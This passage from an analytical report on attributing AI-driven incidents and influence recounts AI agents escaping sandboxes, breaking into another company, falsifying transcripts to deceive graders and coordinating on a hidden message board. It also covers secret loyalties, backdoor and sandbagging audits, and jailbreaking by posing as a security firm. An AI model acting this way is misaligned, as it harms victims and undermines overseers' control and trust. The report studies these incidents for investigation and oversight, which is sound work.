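To learn most directly what happens without the system, the ministry could turn it off for four weeks in randomly chosen departments and compare them with the rest. It would need to measure how many contracts officials complete, how independent evaluators rate the awards, and whether different kinds of bidders win.

The first of these measures is recovery, meaning whether an institution could do the work again without the AI system. If a ministry has only three trained evaluators, and each contract takes one of them two working days to score, they could score about 30 of the 154 contracts that fall due in four weeks. That shortfall would confirm that the ministry depends on the system, but not that the system decides anything.

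Which suppliers win contracts is better evidence of the system's influence. If the five largest suppliers take half the spending while the system is on and a third while it is off, officials apparently choose differently without it. But officials who have absorbed the system's standards will keep applying them when it is off, so an unchanged set of winners does not show that the system lacks influence. Officials might also postpone difficult contracts until the system comes back. To prevent that, the ministry would have to set the list of contracts in advance and require officials to finish it while the system is off.

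A short trial also provides little evidence about skills that fade over years, and the nearest evidence on skills concerns individuals rather than institutions. In a randomised trial, Anthropic gave some software developers AI assistance while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. They did significantly worse than the unassisted developers on a quiz about concepts they had just used. However, the trial tested how well people learn a new skill, not whether they forget an old one. An official who scored bids by hand for twenty years may keep that skill for some time, so recruits who have never done it are the greater worry.

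Removing a tool can improve some people's work. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers with computer assistance. A ministry that measured only average performance could miss a similar loss among its best evaluators.

### Deference outside the laboratory

Few institutions will run experiments on themselves, but AI companies hold records of how millions of people use their products. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that summarised them without exposing users' data. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

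The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. Some users asked the system for permission to make basic decisions. Some sent messages it had written for them and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me".

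Sharma and colleagues sensibly do not treat deference as harmful in itself, so their rates do not measure how often people defer. An official who copies out Claude's view of a bid and is content with it might not be counted. They also had to judge most conversations by their potential to do harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. A single conversation also cannot show a habit that builds up over a thousand of them.

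Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had submitted feedback. A change in who sends feedback or growing trust in AI could explain the increase. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. These ratings, like those from participants who called a biased adviser helpful, are a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys as a test of who is in control.

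Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could gradually lose influence over whole societies, so they propose measures on that scale. For the economy, these include AI's share of national income as distinct from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed material that AI produces. For politics, they suggest AI's role in making policy and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

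Several of these indicators measure how much work AI does, which doesn't show who decides. A country could earn half its income from AI systems that follow human instructions closely, and its laws could grow longer because legislators add exceptions. Counting the corporate decisions that AI makes would be more informative, but someone would first have to establish who made each one, which is the original problem on a much larger scale.

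Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. This amounts to Dahl's measure with the public as A, and a ministry can apply the same measure to its own minister. The minister could order a higher weight for small firms in half the departments, chosen at random, and leave the rules unchanged in the others. If small firms' share of awards rises by eight percentage points where the order applies and by one point elsewhere, the minister has a power of seven points over that outcome. If the two groups show no difference, the order has had no measurable effect, and the ministry then needs to find out whether the cause was the AI system, the officials or a shortage of small firms.

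## What have investigations of real AI incidents shown?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first publicly confirmed case of AI agents attacking another company without anyone telling them to. The victim, the operator and an outside team each published an account, so it is the best case for checking how attribution works when the intruder is an AI system.

The agents, which ran on OpenAI models, were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and blocked their internet access. The agents got out through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran so that agents could install software, and looked for help with the test.

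| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents take the first steps that Hugging Face later traced |
| 11 | They break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion but cannot say which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about an attack on its own systems |
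| 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so in public |

The two companies' accounts agree on this order. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The outside team found that an agent first extracted files from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, about 57 hours later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, but OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July.

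A larger discrepancy concerns who discovered the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face did, but when OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July, it said that its own security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that the alert of 19 July was about a different attack by its agents, and that nothing at the time connected that activity to Hugging Face.

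### What the victim could tell

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by using a language model to sort its security alerts, several of which together pointed to a break-in. It then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concluded that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from end to end. It cited the many thousands of actions spread over short-lived sandboxes, the control channel that kept moving between public web services, and software that looked like a tool for AI security research.

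The final count was about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. An ordinary script could keep up that pace, but it would repeat itself. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that Hugging Face was struck by how fast the intruder replaced a failed approach with a new one. Speed combined with constant improvisation is good evidence of an AI agent. The pattern was easy to see because the agents rarely tried to hide from people.

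However, a criminal who had deployed an AI agent against Hugging Face could have left the same traces. On 16 July the company considered two explanations for the missing safeguards. Either someone had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules, or someone was running a freely downloadable model that had none. In fact, a developer had reduced the safeguards on its own models for a test, and nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face had correctly identified the kind of intruder but had not considered this origin, so Heuer's warning that people are poor at thinking of every hypothesis applied here too.

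The evidence didn't identify the model because the agents used other people's leaked passwords and access keys, and launched much of the attack from a container (a kind of virtual computer) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. While investigating, Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but that alone could have meant that a hacker had broken into OpenAI and was using its server as a relay, much as APT1 used hijacked computers.

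### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff were cleaning up after the attack on their systems when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them. It had also seen the OpenAI server name and the same outside account in its own investigation.

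Any one of these matches could have had another explanation. The agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where other hackers could also have found them, and had used a leaked credential to enter the outside account. But a stranger would have had to use the same credentials, the same storage account and OpenAI's internal server in the same few days. OpenAI's records then confirmed that the agents were responsible, because the agents had described the break-in in their written reasoning while carrying it out. One noted that it had run a command on a Hugging Face machine at 17:24:54.

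OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. The alert was set off by the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert on 19 July and no reason to ask about those credentials the next day. Hugging Face might still have asked OpenAI about the server name, but OpenAI would not yet have suspected its own models.

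OpenAI had also missed several earlier chances:

- On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others answered, and the notes grew into a message board. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent that was probing the network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
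- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found that someone had created an unauthorised user and taken over the service at administrator level. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the known flaw and rebuilt the service. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI had the telemetry for most of that time, but the people who saw parts of the evidence did not connect them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the problem as a software fault. A ministry that found its AI system had altered the scoring rules would make the same mistake if it restored the old rules and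 changed the password but left the system running.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning.

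OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

These numbers depended on how much data the investigators could get. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, they tested how complete this set was by taking random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. When OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, it found that the set covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI then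 supplied almost 1,200 more transcripts for a third visit, some of which overlapped with the first set. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent.

The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries they found were all small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the software that would grade them, not human readers. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler changes. Their finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, which says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but Wijk and colleagues could not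 address the discrepancy because they had not seen OpenAI's report before they published.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI said in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The investigators, however, concluded that many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

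Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked, so that they could try to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags without the attack.

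To estimate motives, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labeled the grader as the main motive in about 60 cases and solutions in about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives often blurred together. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. The figures support the claim that the grader mattered a great deal, but they are too uncertain to show exactly how many agents had each main motive.

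The transcripts also show that agents understood they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, "not HF infra". Another recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. A few considered telling a human, but none did.

Investigators can rarely establish a human hacker's motive from logs, but here the operator had hundreds of separate transcripts recording the intruders' reasons, and they largely agreed. Hugging Face, which had no such transcripts, could see that the intruder had copied private test data and source code, and an analyst would reasonably have inferred theft. Such transcripts don't prove what caused an agent's behaviour, and the investigators had to leave open how training had produced it, but they are much better evidence of motive than investigators had on the officers of Unit 61398.

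### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the period to be examined, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from its last week. The period excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. Before starting, the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had handled the incident, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how training had led to it.

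The investigators could not run the main model to test how it would behave in other conditions. OpenAI told them that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

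The investigators needed that much computing because no small team could read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of the reading. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and wrote that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

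Critics objected to most of these terms. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes complaints about the six days and the narrow scope, and asks why OpenAI had not halted the test when it discovered the message board. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one person wrote that letting a participating model analyse the evidence would "fail catastrophically" if AI systems were conspiring. Another said that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. A third thought that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they could not see how the agents first began to cooperate.

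In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after an incident. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but that they stand by their conclusions. They also call the exercise an excellent precedent and credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data on request.

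The published findings include much that embarrasses OpenAI, such as the 700 attackers and the falsified records, so its power to edit evidently did not keep damaging material out. The choice of questions protected the company more. No outsider was allowed to examine why the test continued after 27 June or who had seen the message board in May, so the public has only OpenAI's word on both points. The investigators could have reduced the risk in the analysis by having another company's model re-read a sample of the transcripts, though a commenter asked whether OpenAI would have permitted this.

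### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic published reports on its own incidents over the following months, and nearly all the public evidence about them comes from Anthropic, the operator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that their instructions wrongly described as simulations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

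Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved recklessly by playing down signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. OpenAI's agents had identified Hugging Face as a real company outside their task. Victims could not have seen this difference in their traffic. The oldest break-in Anthropic found in its July review happened in April, so it took about three months to detect.

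In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported smaller incidents. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

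In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The police had only one message, which looked like any other prank, whereas Hugging Face had 17,600 actions from which to recognise an AI agent. The police had no reason to suspect that an AI company was involved and no practical way to find out which one.

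### Who noticed, and how soon?

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until detection | What identified the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The victim | At most two and a half days | Evidence the two companies compared, then OpenAI's transcripts |
| Misuse of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | About two weeks to the first sighting, 68 days to the alert that ended it | OpenAI's logs |
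| Claude's break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Up to about three months | Anthropic's transcripts |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | About two months, including the time to report it | Anthropic's records |

The victim was quickest to notice the agents in the one case where they did a great deal of damage in its systems. Smaller intrusions were harder to see from outside. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI had to tell the owners. The agents that edited a German wiki are a partial exception because outside researchers found them, but the match was only likely until OpenAI confirmed it.

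All of these attributions relied on a company that kept detailed logs, searched them and admitted what it found. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face would have had strong evidence of an AI agent and a server name that pointed to OpenAI, but no way to tell whether OpenAI was the source or another victim. If the same agents had been running on rented machines for someone who kept no transcripts, there might have been nobody to contact on 20 July. The table is also biased towards operators who look for incidents and publish what they find, so it cannot show how many incidents remain undetected.

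None of these incidents gave an AI system control of an institution. The agents gained administrator rights over some of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's computers, which let them read files and change machines. Neither company's budget, products or staffing came to depend on what the agents preferred, so the incidents did not meet the conditions of divergence and importance. The companies could also take their systems back. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Early on 20 July, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they were using for messages. By 23 July it had shut down the family of models that included the main one, except for one little-used version, which it found six days later.

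That recovery was easier because a large share of the agents on the message board had stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They included all 11 agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they could not find out what it was. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the next day.

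## Was it the AI, a person using it, or neither?

When an institution's decisions drift towards an AI system's outputs, everyone knows which system produced those outputs, so investigators need to find out what caused the drift. Suppose a road builder, Firm A, won 20% of a ministry's road contracts before an AI system began scoring bids, and wins 45% three years later. The ministry knows which model it bought and which officials signed the awards. It doesn't know why Firm A's share grew, and the cause may be a process that nobody intended.

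A table in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI as a threat actor alongside nation states, insiders and terrorists, and gives its motive as "pursuing emergent goals from training". An analyst can look up a nation state's aims, but almost any behaviour could fit a goal that emerged from training. The table also gives misaligned AI the same means of access as a human insider, so evidence about access wouldn't distinguish the two.

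Bollinger and colleagues profiled AI with the Diamond Model, which they believe nobody had formally done for a non-human intruder. They say the comparison with human intruders fails on an AI system's goals and context, its speed and scale, and how little anyone can see of its internal workings. They add that when people hand over control without noticing, an investigator has to study how people responded to the system, which a list of threat actors doesn't cover.

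### Five explanations for the same drift

At least five explanations could account for Firm A's success:

- **A goal of its own.** The system pursues something nobody asked for, such as keeping its place in the ministry, and Firm A's projects happen to depend on the ministry keeping it.
- **A hidden principal.** Somebody has trained or instructed the system to favour Firm A without telling the ministry.
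- **A badly chosen target.** The ministry told the system to reward experience, measured by the number of contracts a firm has completed for the ministry. Every win therefore improves Firm A's next score.
- **Deference.** The system ranks bids sensibly, and Firm A's are often slightly better. Officials used to spread the work among several firms to keep them in business, but they now sign whatever comes first on the list.
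- **An exaggerated or staged story.** Firm A has simply bought two competitors, or an official who did the firm a favour is blaming the software.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A private goal, a hidden principal or a bad target would explain why the system's scores favour Firm A, while deference would explain why nobody corrected for this before making the awards. Finding that officials sign without reading therefore does not rule out the others. The explanations also call for different remedies. If the ministry replaces the model but gives the new one the same bad target, Firm A will keep winning.

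### Which observations separate them?

As in an analysis of competing hypotheses, the useful evidence is whatever fits some explanations and not others.

| Explanation | Who benefits? | Does the pattern appear wherever the model is used? | What happens after a model update? | What do training and instruction records show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal of its own | The system gains access, money or a longer contract | Probably, where it has similar opportunities | It may vanish, or survive if the new model had similar training | No order to favour Firm A; the system's written reasoning may mention the goal |
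| A hidden principal | The same party, even in unrelated decisions | Yes if somebody altered the model itself, no if they altered only the ministry's instructions | It ends, unless the principal can reach the new version | Planted training examples or a concealed instruction |
| A badly chosen target | Any firm that does well on the target | Only where the target is the same | It continues | The target, in plain view |
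| Deference | Whichever firm the system ranks first | Only where officials rarely check | The winners may change, but officials still sign | Nothing unusual |
| An exaggerated or staged story | Whoever spreads the story | No | Nothing changes | An ordinary cause, or a person's instructions |

Firm A's profits are weak evidence by themselves, because the firm gains under most of these explanations. The evidence would be stronger if the system also favored Firm A in planning disputes and late-payment claims, where experience earns no points.

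The ministry can test the model and the target separately on past contracts. Suppose it takes 200 contracts that Firm A bid on and scores them with its own model and another company's, using first the current target and then a revised one. With the current target, the ministry's model ranks Firm A first 90 times and the other model does so 88 times. With the revised target, the counts fall to 52 and 50. Changing the target shifts the count by 38 and changing the model shifts it by two, so the target is the likely cause. If the ministry's model had ranked Firm A first about 90 times under either target, and the other model about 50 times, the cause would more likely be the ministry's model or its hidden instructions.

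In that case, the ministry could swap the names on the bids. If Firm A's name wins even on a rival's bid, the system favours the firm rather than the offer. But this wouldn't show that anybody had arranged the preference, since a model can also pick up a firm's good reputation from its training text.

A case from July 2025 shows how hard that last step is. Users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said that this was unintended and had emerged from the model's knowledge of its origins. Musk was the obvious beneficiary and the behavior came from the model, as one would expect if it had a hidden principal. But by xAI's account, nobody had asked for the behavior, and outsiders would need the company's training and instruction records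 to check.

### Secret loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who use or audit it. Such loyalties vary in when they take effect and what they make the model do. A model with a narrow loyalty may wait for a password and then do one fixed thing, such as insert a known flaw into a program. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose whatever action served that actor best. The narrow kind is already feasible, but it is not yet known whether current methods can produce the broad kind.

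*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to use AI to seize power, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also do so. An executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could then do the same to its successor, until armies and ministries were using AI systems without knowing of this loyalty. If this happened, a pattern that survived a model update would not rule out the model's developer as the one responsible.

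Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult. It expected this to change as AI took over building AI. It was also unsure whether hiding a loyalty would stay easier than finding one, since detection would improve too. It worried most that auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

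### What audits for hidden objectives have found

Researchers test auditors by planting a secret in a model and asking people who don't know it to find it. Anthropic ran the best-known exercise in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One group trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

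One model is too few to judge audits in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to admit to it. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue. The agent did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools.

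These rates come from lenient scoring, because the agent could name ten possible behaviours and succeed if any was right. A ministry trying to find out who was secretly steering its system would need a narrower answer than a list of ten suspects. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the agent's success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A confession from an AI system is therefore poor evidence unless something else supports it.

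*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the test closest to the ministry's problem. Lamerton and Roger trained three small models to encourage users who already held extreme views to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, when the act would help one particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

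Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, such as asking directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. They gave the auditor different amounts of information:

- An auditor who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never detected it.
- An auditor who also knew what kind of conversation triggered it, but not whom it served, never detected it either.
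- An auditor who knew the politician's name succeeded in at most 17% of attempts with any method, and often in none.

Knowing which firm the AI may be loyal to greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If the ministry has 50 regular bidders, can think of 20 situations that might trigger a loyalty, and tests each combination 20 times, it needs 20,000 trials. If its award figures already point to Firm A, it needs 400. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly calls the specific principal a "foothold" for defenders, which a system with a goal of its own would not offer. The ministry would still need control models for comparison. Even when auditors knew everything, the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of audits, but the version they had never trained to be loyal did so in 70%.

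Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, three conversations received the top rating, and one of them was poisoned. They argue that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but warn that an attacker could write training data that looks innocent. A ministry that buys a finished model usually has no training data to check.

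Auditors can also blame a harmless system. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models and asked which were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. Two were, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right.

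Training on one correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Similarly, the ministry might be able to replace a suspect system safely without learning whether its suspicion was right.

In all four studies, somebody planted the behaviour. The results therefore apply more directly to cases with a hidden principal than to cases where a goal arose by accident, which may leave no poisoned data to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues think accidental ones could be easier to detect if the model reasons about its strategy in writing, or harder if it adapts to resist the auditors.

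### When there are people behind the AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, and estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the campaign's peak, the AI made several requests per second, far more than a person could.

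People were nevertheless in charge of the important decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the human operator worked for only two to ten minutes, compared with one to four hours for Claude. The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and by breaking the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately.

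A victim would have found it hard to tell this campaign from the attack on Hugging Face, because only the AI company could see whether a person had chosen the target.

Outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. An analysis in SC Media noted that the company had expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the attack, but hadn't explained its method or published indicators, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. It added that this didn't make the attribution wrong. The Stack's *backlash over anthropic ai cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who dismissed Anthropic's paper as "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies, were manipulating him.

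The critics' case is stronger against Anthropic's claim about who employed the operators than against its account of what Claude did. Anthropic ran the model, so it had direct records of what the operators asked for and how Claude responded. It also reported facts that make its product look worse, such as that Claude invented findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work. But those records don't show who employed the operators. When Mandiant accused Unit 61398, it at least published login counts and addresses that critics could check.

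The apparent AI activity on Moltbook was partly a performance by people. The site opened in January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, and people soon shared posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or plot to hide from humans. The security firm Wiz then found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents. The site didn't check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one.

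Ning Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), tried to use timing to distinguish AI agents acting on their own from people directing them. The software behind many of the agents activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person had stepped in. Li could trace none of six viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent, and three began with accounts that posted irregularly. Timing is easy to fake, but the study is still a good reason to check whether a person was behind a post before treating it as evidence of an AI's goals.

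### Why many copies may behave alike

Suppose the ministry learns that 40 governments use the same model, and that in 36 of them it ranks Firm A above its main rival. This wouldn't by itself show that the copies were acting together, because copies of the same model can favor the same firm without coordinating. The chance of at least 36 out of 40 choosing Firm A would be about one in 11 million if each evaluator had independently tossed a coin, but the copies aren't independent in that way.

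The calculation is wrong because it treats copies of a model as independent. The copies have the same training, so they will tend to rank similar bids similarly, and the 36 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 36. Tests for coordinated social media accounts would flag these copies even if they had never contacted each other.

Evidence of coordination has to show that information passed between the copies. Investigators knew that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated because of the messages the agents exchanged, not because the agents were alike. The ministry could also test for coordination by telling only its own copy that Firm A had gone bankrupt. If copies elsewhere also stopped recommending the firm, the news must have reached them.

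The pattern would be harmful even if the copies had not coordinated. Firm A would still dominate road building in 36 countries, and its rivals would be just as badly off.

### Can an AI system have intentions?

Some researchers think people are far too quick to see intentions in AI systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes and badly wanted to believe them. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming. It has too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and no clear theory of what scheming is, and it uses words such as "pretend" that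 already assume intent. They don't deny that AI systems might one day scheme, but they want better evidence.

This criticism applies strongly to screenshots that users post online, and less to the audits, whose designers knew which models had a hidden behaviour. Taylor and colleagues also included harmless models, and the false accusations that followed support Summerfield and colleagues' warning. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack fall in between, because they are far more than an anecdote but lack control conditions.

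An investigator can avoid part of the dispute by defining goals by behaviour, so that a system has a goal if it finds another way to the same result when its usual way is blocked. In the ministry's old files, an analyst could remove the points for experience that put Firm A ahead. If the system was only following a bad target, it should then rank the firm lower. If it began to praise Firm A's delivery dates, and then its safety record once the analyst removed the dates too, it would be steering towards Firm A, whatever it did or didn't experience. The test can't show whether the goal was the system's own or came from someone secretly directing it, so the investigator would still need the training and instruction records.

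### Does responsibility settle the question?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea of AI systems breaking loose. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes remarks he made in Austin in September 2026. He called AI agents tools and said that whoever wields a hammer should suffer the consequences. He also said that companies had announced that their agents had escaped control, but that the audit trails showed "they were instructed to go do things and they did it".

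Ferguson has good reason to be suspicious. A company facing a lawsuit may prefer to blame a rogue machine rather than careless staff, so an investigator has to consider whether its story is exaggerated. But his factual claim is only partly right about Hugging Face, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack a test server, not another company.

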